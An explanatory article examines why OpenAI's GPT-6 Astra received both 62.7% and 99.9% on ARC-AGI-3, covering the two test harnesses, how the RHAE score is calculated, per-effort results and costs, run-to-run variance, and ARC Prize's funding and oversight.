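# Why GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

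## What happened when GPT-6 Astra was released?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released the AI model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company advertised a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The percentage reflects how many actions a model needs compared with a human baseline. On the day of the release, the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test, published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

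ARC Prize ran Astra under two sets of conditions and recorded both the 62.7% and the 99.9% itself. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software around a model that shows it the task, passes on its actions and controls what information it keeps between requests. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its results table that it had used its own setup.

### Models, memory and harnesses

A model such as Astra is a program trained on very large amounts of data to produce text in response to input. It processes and produces text in tokens, which are chunks that average somewhat less than an English word. People usually use a model through an application such as ChatGPT. Developers use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model and get replies. ARC Prize tests commercial models through an API.

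OpenAI charges API customers by the token. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with surcharges for very long inputs and a discount for input that the system has recently processed. At the basic rates, a request with 100,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs $1.25. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, a note written on launch day, the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that Anthropic charges the same prices for its competing models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

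The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time. Astra's holds 1,050,000 tokens, enough for several long novels, and up to 922,000 of those tokens can be input. However large its window, a model retains nothing by itself from one request to the next, so each new request has to include any information about earlier events that the model will use. In a game that takes hundreds of turns, the designers of the harness decide whether to include the whole history, the most recent part of it, a summary, or only the notes that the model wrote for itself.

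Suppose a woman is assembling a wardrobe over several evenings without instructions. On Tuesday she discovers that the long screws split the back panel. If she forgets everything overnight except what she wrote on a card, and she did not write down the point about the screws, she may well split another panel on Wednesday. If she remembers Tuesday's thinking, she carries on from where she stopped. Her skill is the same in both cases, but her score would be quite different if it were based on how many mistakes she made.

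Some press accounts have described harnesses more loosely. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune report, calls a harness "basically a set of tools the model can use" to complete a task. Some harnesses supply tools, such as a place to run computer code, but according to ARC Prize, the two that produced Astra's headline scores differ in what the model carries over from earlier turns.

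Models like Astra also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before acting. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels: none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Ordinary customers can use only the last five, because the public API does not support "none" for this model, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% at max effort with one harness and 99.9% at high effort with another.

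### The launch

OpenAI held a closed briefing for reporters before the release. Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, focused largely on computer use, the model's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen as a person would. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, said Astra's development was OpenAI's largest training run and the first to use more than 100,000 graphics processors at the company's Stargate site in Texas. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and told reporters he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, or artificial general intelligence. OpenAI and ARC Prize define that term differently.

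The first press reports appeared at 11 a.m. Pacific time. In the second paragraph of its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A model saturates a benchmark when it scores so close to the ceiling that the test can no longer separate good models from better ones. OpenAI also wrote there that Astra had saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

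That paragraph doesn't mention a harness. OpenAI disclosed it much further down, in a footnote to the 99.9% in the results table. It wrote there that it had run Astra with its "responses API harness", which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and that the changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". The Responses API is the main way OpenAI's customers use its models.

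Readers of the footnote learned that the conditions were not the usual ones, but OpenAI did not name the two settings there. Neither the text of the announcement nor its table includes the 62.7%, so readers could not tell from the announcement how much the settings mattered. OpenAI's assurance that the settings were not made for the test is easier to check. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, lists ways of preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations among the company's general API features, and OpenAI had already offered them with its previous model family, GPT-5.6.

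*'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026), a VentureBeat article published at the moment of release, pointed out OpenAI's note on its harness and warned that comparisons with other models were not straightforward. Franzen, who had received launch materials in advance, gave Astra's score as 98.6%, a third number that has caused some confusion. It matches ARC Prize's result for Astra at max effort with the more generous harness. The 99.9% is the result at high effort with the same harness, and OpenAI noted under its table that it reports the best score at any effort level. The difference between 98.6% and 99.9% is therefore unrelated to the dispute over harnesses.

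### ARC Prize's announcement

ARC Prize began in 2024 as a competition based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a series of tests devised by François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras. Chollet set up the competition with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. It became a non-profit foundation in 2025, with both founders on its board and Greg Kamradt as president. The ARC Prize Foundation says its purpose is to accelerate the development of AGI, which it believes will take more than scaling up existing models. It therefore does not oppose the technology, but it is not an obvious ally of a company that presents its largest training run as a step towards AGI.

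The ARC Prize Foundation's post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores in its first sentence, 62.7% and then 99.9%. Chollet and Knoop reviewed the post before publication. Both scores are for the Semi-Private set, a collection of unpublished games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models through their providers' interfaces.

| Condition | What the model carries forward | Reasoning effort | Score |
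|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | Only the notes it chooses to keep | max | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter harness | Context managed with the provider's own features | high | 99.9% |

The Standard harness is ARC Prize's minimal setup, which is the same for every company's model. The Provider Adapter harness ("Provider Adapter") is a second test condition that uses whatever context-management features the model's provider has built. Some early accounts, including Willison's, called it OpenAI's harness. OpenAI built the features, but ARC Prize carried out the runs, listed the results beside the Standard ones, and announced that it would report both conditions on its leaderboard from then on.

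ARC Prize's post called both scores state of the art and Astra's results "a major milestone worth celebrating", but said it was not claiming the model is AGI. By September 5, OpenAI's announcement included an endorsement from Kamradt, who wrote that Astra had surpassed the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The endorsement does not mention a harness. ARC Prize's post reports the 96% for Provider Adapter at max effort, so the figure does not describe the run that scored 62.7%.

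Some of the press reported both results within hours. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) gave them in its opening paragraph, and Willison's note of the same day also included both. Fortune updated Forlini's article on September 4 to clarify the results and the conditions behind them. The updated version gives 66% for the Standard harness, but ARC Prize's figure is 62.7%.

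### Who could use Astra, and when

Very few people could try Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) for that day said that access was going to "a limited set of organizations" and that Astra was "not yet generally available". The first users included members of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved cybersecurity defenders. OpenAI had already delayed the model for extra safety testing after finding that its hacking abilities could reach the "Critical" level in the company's internal risk framework. A spokesperson told Forlini that the release was also staged because Astra is a very large model and OpenAI needed time to add computing capacity.

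The wider release started a day later, on September 4. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reports that ChatGPT Plus subscribers began to receive Astra that day, but only in Work, an agent for longer office tasks, and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Using Astra in the ordinary chat window required a more expensive plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the rollout "messy", and the company compensated paying users for each day they had to wait. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives September 8 as the launch date on Amazon's cloud service. That same week, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* page for businesses listed the model as available in Work, Codex and the API.

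So most of the people who first argued publicly about the two scores had not used the model. Willison said that he hadn't. Earlier access would have helped them only partly, because the Semi-Private games are unpublished and outsiders cannot repeat either of the headline runs. They can, however, use ARC Prize's freely available testing software to run Astra on the Public set, the published ARC-AGI-3 games that anyone can play or test on.

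## How does ARC-AGI-3 work, and what does a percentage on it mean?

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small, turn-based puzzle games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action. The grid changes only after the player acts. ARC Prize identifies each game by a four-character code and doesn't publish the informal titles, because a title could give away the game's aim.

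### One game from start to finish

The game ls20 was one of three that ARC Prize made public in a 2025 preview. As Rudakov, Shock and Cowley describe in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the player moves around a grid in four directions. The first level has a door, a key and an object that changes the key's shape, and the player can exit through the door only once the key has the right shape. A bar on the screen shows how many steps remain before the level restarts. The second level adds items that give the player more steps, and the third gives the key a colour as well as a shape. The preview version has eight levels, and on the last one the player can see only part of the game. The released version has seven levels.

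The player gets none of this explanation. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), prints the full instructions for models. They begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and otherwise cover only how to reply. The model receives each frame as text, along with the current level number and a list of the available actions. It has to find out that the direction keys move one particular block, that touching another object changes the key, and that it should reach the door. The only sign of success is that the next level appears.

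Controls vary from game to game. ARC Prize's documentation lists four directions and a general-purpose action, which might rotate an object in one game and pick it up in another. Some games also have an undo, or let the player click on any of 4,096 cells, which is too many to try one by one. The player can restart the current level at any time. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a restart counts as an action and can't take the player back to an earlier level.

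ARC Prize deliberately makes the first level of each game easy. Someone pressing keys at random would clear the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 tries. The designers tested later levels with up to a million steps of random play to make sure that luck alone did not clear them. Those levels are harder mainly because the player has to combine rules from earlier in the game. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) counts 354 separate rules in the 25 published games, or about 14 per game. The study also recorded people thinking aloud as they played. One player guessed that drawing a certain yellow pattern would teleport the character, then drew it and checked where the character ended up. Later the character landed somewhere unexpected, and the player began to suspect that its size mattered.

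A theory that works on one level can also fail on the next. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent cleared the first level of the game wa30 on the theory that it was pushing boxes. It failed the second by relying on the same theory.

### What the games test

ARC Prize designed the games to test four abilities: exploration, modeling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In ls20, exploration means trying the controls and touching objects to see what happens. Modeling means working out from those trials that one object changes the key. Goal-setting means deciding, without being told, that the door is worth reaching. Planning and execution means finding a route that fixes the key and reaches the door before the steps run out, and adjusting the plan if something unexpected happens.

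The designers tried to keep outside knowledge from helping. They limited themselves to what they call core knowledge, such as simple geometry, gravity and bouncing, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They ruled out letters, numbers and cultural conventions like green for "go".

In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, and ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. All the information is there from the start, and there are no moves. An average task takes people about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to find the information by trying things, and every attempt uses actions. The foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the series' first major change of format. ARC Prize also had reason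 to think that models had become too familiar with the old format. While testing Google's Gemini 3 on it, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning used the correct colour code for ARC tasks, which the prompt had not mentioned.

### How ARC Prize calculates the score

The percentage is Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"), which compares a model's moves in the game with a human baseline. Only moves count, so a model can reason for an hour between two moves, at any cost, without affecting its score.

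The baseline for a level comes from people playing the game for the first time. ARC Prize ranks only those who completed the level, from fewest actions to most, and takes the upper median, which is third place if four or five people finished.

If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the model took to complete it, then

level score = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

A level that the model doesn't complete scores zero. Because the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions is squared, a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. This is meant to penalise trial and error. Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program that explored the preview games systematically and cleared a median of 30 out of 52 levels in eight-hour runs. It did well in the preview competition, which ranked entries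 by levels completed, but the time limit allowed up to 96,000 actions per game. With that many actions, it would score almost nothing under RHAE. ARC Prize now stops a model on any level once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, since completing the level then would score only 4%.

The maximum of 1.15 gives some credit for beating the baseline. A model reaches it by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and gains nothing from using even fewer. The equation in the technical report places the cap inside the square, which would allow level scores of up to 132%. This seems to be a mistake, because the report's text gives the maximum as 115%, and *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for visual games, gives the official scoring program's formula with the cap outside the square.

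Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of one, level 2 a weight of two, and so on. For a game with *n* levels, of which the model completes the first *k*,

game score = min( (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*), (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *n* × *S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*) )

where *S*₁ is the score for level 1, and so on. The second expression is the weighted average of the level scores. The first is a ceiling, which prevents fast play on the early levels from making up for later levels that the model never finished. The score for the whole test is the plain average of the game scores, as a percentage.

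ARC Prize revised this formula before it tested Astra. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no level could score more than 100%, and the baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize found that the second-best player's result on at least one level depended on a lucky early choice, and that a single poor level could keep people below 100% even if they easily beat the baseline on almost all the others. It therefore switched to the median player and raised the per-level cap to 115%, which it said added about half a percentage point to scores. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) dates the change to April 14. The same update included new versions of 15 of the 25 public games, according to ARC Prize's changelog. ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, has the same rules,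 so they apply to both Astra's 62.7% and its 99.9%.

### A worked example

Take an invented game with six levels. The model starts well, wastes moves on levels 3 and 5, and never works out level 6.

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (cut from 1.56) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
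| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 60 | 300, then stopped | 0 | 0 |
| Total (weights: 21) | | | | 7.71 |

The game score is 7.71 / 21, or 36.7%. The model completed five of the six levels, but it lost more than half of the possible points on the unfinished level and the two it completed slowly. Even if it had matched the human baseline on all five completed levels, it would have scored 15 / 21, or 71.4%.

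So Astra's 62.7% reflects both the levels it completed and the number of actions it took, not the share of games it solved. A model would get that score if it completed every level of every game but took about 26% more actions than the baseline on each level. It would also get roughly that score with perfect results on 34 or 35 of the 55 Semi-Private games and no levels completed in the rest. The score can be far below the share of levels completed. *Workspace Optimization* cites a system from the company Symbolica that completed 113 of 182 public levels, or 62%, but scored 36.08%.

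The 62.7% alone doesn't separate the points Astra lost through slow play from those it lost on levels it never finished. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page notes that ARC Prize publishes results for individual games only for the public set.

### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize released its human data in April 2026. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it invited 458 members of the general public to a testing centre in San Francisco. The technical report instead gives 486 participants, who tried 414 candidate games between them. Participants had 90-minute sessions and one attempt at each game, and weren't told that the games were related to AI. They received about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved.

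The published part of the data consists of 342 attempts at the 25 public games. In 145 of these, or 42%, the player finished the whole game. Some games were much harder than others:

| Game | Attempts | Finished the game |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 |
| g50t | 14 | 3 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, it means that at least two participants, working independently, finished each of the 135 games. The claim would hold even if no single person could finish them all. ARC Prize revised or left out any game that too few people could finish.

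*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's July post about the memory settings it later used for Astra, estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI didn't show its calculation, but the number is plausible. More than half of the attempts ended before the last level, and the last levels carry the most weight. Someone who gave up on ls20 after five of its seven levels could score at most 15/28, or 54%. Testers who finished a level were on average no faster than the baseline, since the baseline is the median of their own results, and the squaring in the scoring formula lowers the slower testers' scores further.

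I would not read the 48% as a limit on what ordinary people can do, though, because many testers seem to have moved on before their time ran out. ARC Prize asked people to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30, but the median unsuccessful attempt across all the games in the study lasted only 5.9 minutes.

*momom2's Shortform*, a post on an online forum, objects that ARC Prize chose a measure that guarantees high human scores, punishes anything below human level and hides anything above it. The first complaint is fair when applied to ARC Prize's publicity. At launch, ARC Prize contrasted humans' 100% with scores below 1% for AI, but the human figure was the share of games that people could solve, while the AI figure was RHAE. The average tester's 48% is the better comparison, at least on the public games. The post also calls the measure close to binary, but this is an overstatement,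 since a model that takes 20% more actions than the baseline still gets 69% for the level. The post is right that the measure hides performance above human level, because RHAE can't distinguish a model that takes slightly fewer actions than the baseline from one that takes half as many.

### How can a model score 99.9% if it beats the median on only 96% of levels?

Part of the answer is that the 96% comes from the max-effort run, which scored 98.6%, not the high-effort run, which scored 99.9%.

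A model can also score 100% on a game without beating the baseline on every level, because the extra credit for fast levels makes up for slow ones. Suppose a model plays the six-level game above and earns 1.15 on each of the first five levels, but takes 75 actions on the last one, where the baseline is 60, and so earns only 0.64 there. The weighted average is (15 × 1.15 + 6 × 0.64) / 21, or 100.4%, which the ceiling reduces to 100%. Under the rules of March 2026, the same performance would have scored 89.7%.

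But extra credit can't make up for an unfinished level. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives Astra's best score as 99.95%. Over 55 games, the missing 0.05 points add up to less than 3% of one game's score. Failing only the last level of a game would cost at least 18% of that game's score, because no public game has more than ten levels. Astra therefore almost certainly finished every level of every game in the 99.9% run.

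### The public and Semi-Private sets

ARC Prize divides the 135 games into three sets. The Public set has 25 games with 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026). The Semi-Private set has 55 games, and a fully private set for the foundation's prize competition has another 55. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize sends the Semi-Private games to the company that runs it. ARC Prize requires these companies to agree not to keep the data, but accepts that some information could leak over time, so it calls the set semi-private.

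ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. In its April 2026 technical report, it wrote that it had deliberately made the public games "materially easier" than the private ones. Its *Official Testing Policy*, which mentions Astra and so must be more recent, says that the public games are harder than the Semi-Private ones and that a model should score up to 15 points higher on the Semi-Private set. Neither document explains the change.

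The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before Astra, fit the older account better. With ARC Prize's own harness, it scored 13.3% on the Public set and 7.8% on the Semi-Private set. One possible reason is that anyone can study the public games, so material about them may end up in a model's training data. Chance could also contribute. Each public game is worth four percentage points and ARC Prize bases its scores on single runs, so one or two lucky games would be enough to produce the whole 5.5-point gap.

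## How did ARC Prize test Astra, and what did it record?

ARC Prize tests commercial models under a published policy. For each new model, it writes a configuration file with the model's name, the reasoning levels to test and the token limits. It then runs the model through its open-source benchmarking software. According to the software's documentation, *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, anyone with the right API keys can install it and start a run with one command.

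On each turn, the software sends the model a frame and looks for an action in the reply. The model can give the action in ordinary text or as a short piece of structured data. If the structured data is malformed, the software prompts the model again. ARC Prize doesn't count these retries as actions, though they add to the cost of a run.

By default, ARC Prize gives models no tools. They can't run code, and they can't search the web because a query could leak the unpublished games. ARC Prize must state any exception in the configuration file. It also tested Astra in a third harness that let the model write and run programs, but its staff reported those runs separately, and they don't count toward either headline score. ARC Prize can't fully control tool use because it sees only what goes into a company's API and what comes out. It has acknowledged that a model could use its own tools in between.

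ARC Prize sends the Semi-Private games only to companies that have signed a zero data retention agreement, and OpenAI offers these terms for Astra to eligible API customers. ARC Prize also compares models' scores on the Public and Semi-Private sets over time, because a narrowing gap could mean that the private games have leaked. The gap is currently hard to interpret because ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder.

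ARC Prize publishes move-by-move replays of Astra's games, but the examples it links to are public games, such as s5i5. Outsiders therefore can't watch the games that produced the 62.7% and 99.9% scores.

### Did the Standard harness change before September?

Astra's 62.7% is comparable with scores from earlier in 2026 only if ARC Prize's own harness stayed the same. Its name changed between April, when ARC Prize described its official setup as using no harness, and July, when OpenAI called that setup the official harness.

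The descriptions are compatible, though. In April, the model's instructions stated that its entire reply would be carried to the next turn. In July, OpenAI wrote that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action but kept past moves and the brief notes that went with them. It also used rolling truncation, which dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Since the model decides what to write in its replies, this could easily be the arrangement ARC Prize described in September, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses.

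ARC Prize's other statements also suggest continuity. Its launch-day post on X, reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), used the word "new" only for the Provider Adapter. Neither that post nor the testing policy mentions a revision. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* sorts all ARC-AGI-3 results into the two conditions and has no label for a retired version. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) has no entry after April 14, but this is weak evidence because the log covers the games and the scoring, not the benchmarking software, which is a separate project.

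So the Standard harness is very probably the July harness under a new name, though there may be smaller changes. The September description doesn't mention the 175,000-character limit, for example, or say which of OpenAI's programming interfaces ARC Prize used for the Standard runs. The choice of interface was already in dispute in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one question was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface without features that Anthropic's API already offered.

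### The twelve results

ARC Prize ran Astra on the Semi-Private set at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
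| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness, where the best and worst runs were 45 points apart. With Provider Adapter, they were only about three points apart. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points more with Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none (the bottom row) than in the Standard harness at max effort.

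Each headline score is the best of six runs. Reporting the best run matters little for the Standard harness, because that run used max effort, which would be expected to score highest. With Provider Adapter, the best score came at high effort, and the six runs averaged 98.3%. If ARC Prize had decided in advance to report only max effort, the scores would have been 62.7% and 98.6%, a gap of 35.9 points instead of 37.2.

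Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize's post doesn't comment on this. One possible explanation is that, with no private reasoning, the model works through the problem in its reply, which the harness keeps. With low reasoning, it may do a little of that work in private, where the harness discards it, and write less in the reply.

Across the Public and Semi-Private sets and all six efforts, ARC Prize counted 167 combinations of game and effort that Astra solved in both harnesses. If ARC Prize ran all 80 games at every effort, there were 480 combinations. Astra solved nearly everything with Provider Adapter, at least on the Semi-Private set, so it probably solved close to 167 combinations in the Standard harness, or about 35%. This suggests that Astra lost many of its points in the Standard harness on games it never finished,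 and not only through slow play.

Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on those 167 combinations, so the saving doesn't come only from games where the Standard runs got stuck.

ARC Prize promised in September to label each condition clearly on its leaderboard, but it doesn't do so in its separate list of results. There, it gives a single ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.95% for GPT-6 and doesn't mention a harness. The same column includes GPT-5.6's score of 7.78%, which came from the Standard conditions.

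### Why did more reasoning cost less?

The costs in the table are what a customer would pay at OpenAI's published prices, not what the runs cost OpenAI. Customers pay for reasoning as output, at five times the input rate, yet the max-effort run was the cheapest in both harnesses.

ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but the likely reason is that Astra needed fewer turns when it reasoned more. Every action requires a new request that resends the earlier history. OpenAI reported in July that most of this history consists of game grids, which take about one token per character. A full history of 175,000 characters would then cost about $1.75 to send at the basic rate, as much as 35,000 tokens of reasoning. An extra 10,000 tokens of reasoning on every turn would add 50 cents per turn, but the total cost would still fall if the number of turns dropped by more than about 22%. OpenAI's discount for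 recently processed input would make the history cheaper and the saving smaller.

With Provider Adapter, the cost falls steadily as effort rises. The exception in the Standard harness is low effort, which cost less than medium or none. This fits the same explanation, because ARC Prize limits the actions per level, so a model that gets stuck early adds no cost for later levels. At low effort, Astra probably got stuck early in many games. At medium or none it got further, but slowly, and so took more turns in total.

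The 62.7% run cost about $475 per game, and the 99.9% run cost about $342. ARC Prize compared these costs with its payments to human testers, which came to about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses.

### How much could chance have changed the scores?

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. Models' replies vary from one run to the next, and an early lucky guess can change the rest of a game, so a second run at the same settings would probably give a somewhat different score.

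Without results for individual games, nobody outside ARC Prize can calculate how different, but it is possible to work out an upper limit. The score for a game lies between 0 and 1, and it varies most if the model either gets everything or nothing. If luck in one game doesn't affect the others, then for *n* games and an expected score of *p*,

standard deviation of the total ≤ √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

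With 55 games and an expected score of 62.7%, the standard deviation of the score is at most 6.5 percentage points. In that worst case, repeated runs could easily range from about 50% to 76%. The real variation is probably smaller, because the model is likely to do consistently well on some games and badly on others.

The 37-point gap between the harnesses is too large to plausibly be due to chance. It is nearly six times the upper limit on the standard deviation, and Astra scored at least 35 points higher with Provider Adapter at all six effort levels. Smaller differences are less conclusive. The 3.4 points between max and xhigh in the Standard harness are worth less than two games. With Provider Adapter, the whole range from 96.7% to 99.9% could be due to chance, so the results don't show that high effort is better than max.

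The dip at low effort in the Standard harness is harder to dismiss as chance. The difference between 17.5% and 35.2% equals almost ten games, which is slightly more than two standard deviations even if the variation between runs were as large as possible.

The Next Web noticed that Chollet gave Astra's Standard harness score as 66% in a post, which may also be where Fortune got its number. The 66% could come from an earlier or incomplete run, or it could be a mistake. The 3.3-point difference from 62.7% is well within what a repeat run might produce.

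### The $10,000 limit

ARC Prize's policy limits each run on the Semi-Private set to $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more, from $17,332 to almost five times the limit. At list prices, the twelve runs cost about $358,500 in total, excluding any runs on the public games. The leaderboard page has a similar rule limiting it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

ARC Prize doesn't explain the exception in its policy, which mentions Astra by name, or in the launch post. The limit may be out of date. The leaderboard page still has a note about an ARC-AGI-2 result that ARC Prize estimated using the pricing of o1-pro, a much older OpenAI model. ARC Prize wrote in April that it cut models off at five times the baseline because testing a strong reasoning model on ARC-AGI-3 would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

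ARC Prize may also have paid much less than the listed amounts, because its policy lets it accept free API credits from AI companies if it discloses them. The launch post doesn't say whether OpenAI provided any for these runs. Either way, ARC Prize should update the rule, because if it waived the limit for some models and enforced it for others, the limit would determine which models get a score.

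### Who funds ARC Prize, and who checks its work?

ARC Prize depends on donations from individuals, foundations and AI companies, so it is partly funded by the industry whose models it tests. When it announced its first donations from AI companies, five companies were contributing to the development of ARC-AGI-3. It said the money would pay for more and better games, technical infrastructure, and wider access for researchers.

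Under the policy, donors get no special access to the unpublished games, have no say in the methods, and can't delay or withhold results. Board members and staff must disclose any personal interest in a company whose models they test, including shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs. Anyone with such an interest must stay out of decisions about testing that company or publishing its results.

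These rules address personal conflicts of interest better than they address the foundation's general dependence on AI companies. ARC Prize did publish Astra's lower score on launch day and put it first, which is somewhat reassuring about that dependence.

Companies can also influence the test by argument. In July, OpenAI publicly criticised the official harness, and The Decoder reported Chollet's reply that the two organisations had already discussed the testing of OpenAI's models at length. He considered general API settings acceptable if they were available to all customers, had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3, and were clearly reported along with the cost. Provider Adapter results for Astra appeared five weeks later. The new condition began with a company's complaint about its own model's score, although the discussion was at least partly public and the condition is also open to other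 companies' features.

An independent academic panel reviews ARC Prize's policy and methods. Its founding members were the psychologist Todd Gureckis of New York University and three researchers in computing and AI: Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, Vishal Misra of Columbia University and Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA. The current policy lists all of them except Van den Broeck. The panel doesn't review every result. The foundation thanks five people for reading its Astra post before publication, and none of them is on the panel.

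## What does OpenAI's setup let the model remember?

With Provider Adapter, Astra keeps its private reasoning from earlier turns. When the history gets too long, Astra continues from a condensed version. In the Standard harness, it keeps only its replies, and it loses those after a while.

### A turn in the Standard harness

In the game ls20, for example, the player has to give a key the right shape before leaving through a door. On turn 9, the harness sends Astra the instructions, the grids from the first eight turns, Astra's eight replies and the new grid. In its private reasoning, Astra might then work out that the key changed shape when the player touched a certain object, that one more touch will make the key match the door, and that the door will then be seven moves away. It replies with an action and perhaps a short note.

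The harness passes the action to the game and adds the reply to the history, but it discards the private reasoning. On turn 10, Astra's input includes its past moves but not the reasoning behind them. It can carry on with the plan if its note on turn 9 mentioned the object, the extra touch and the door, but if it wrote only "moving up", it has to work out the plan again from the grids.

In its September software, ARC Prize tells the model, "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply", according to *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026), a Microsoft researcher's study of the two harnesses. In April, ARC Prize told the model only that its whole reply would be carried to the next turn. If ARC Prize added the newer instruction after it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, that model played under slightly worse conditions than Astra.

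Notes don't last indefinitely either. Once the history passes 175,000 characters, the Standard harness starts dropping the oldest turns, including the model's replies. A note therefore survives only if the model copies it into a newer reply before the old one is dropped. Lencevicius found this limit still in place in the September 21 version of the software.

### How soon do old turns disappear?

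Each grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, and ARC Prize's *game schema* gives each cell a whole number from 0 to 15 for its colour. The number of characters depends on how the harness writes these numbers out:

| How the grid is written | Characters per grid | Grids in 175,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| One character per cell, with line breaks | 4,160 | 42 |
| Single digits separated by commas | 8,321 | 21 |
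| Single digits separated by commas and spaces | 12,416 | 14 |
| Two-digit numbers separated by commas and spaces | 16,512 | 10 |

The estimate leaves out the instructions and notes, which take up little of the space. In July, OpenAI reported a ratio of about one token per character. Since its older tokenisers joined up to three neighbouring digits into one token, this ratio suggests that something separates the numbers. If so, about 10 to 21 grids would fit.

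The number of turns could be even lower, because one action can produce several grids. If an object slides across the screen, for example, the game returns a grid for each step of the movement. Lencevicius measured how quickly the history fills up by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games, using versions of the harness that summarise the history at 175,000 tokens. On average, these versions summarised it every 5.6 to 6.9 turns. Four games are a small sample, and Gemini may use a different number of tokens per grid than GPT-6 Astra, but old turns in the Standard harness could well disappear after fewer than ten moves.

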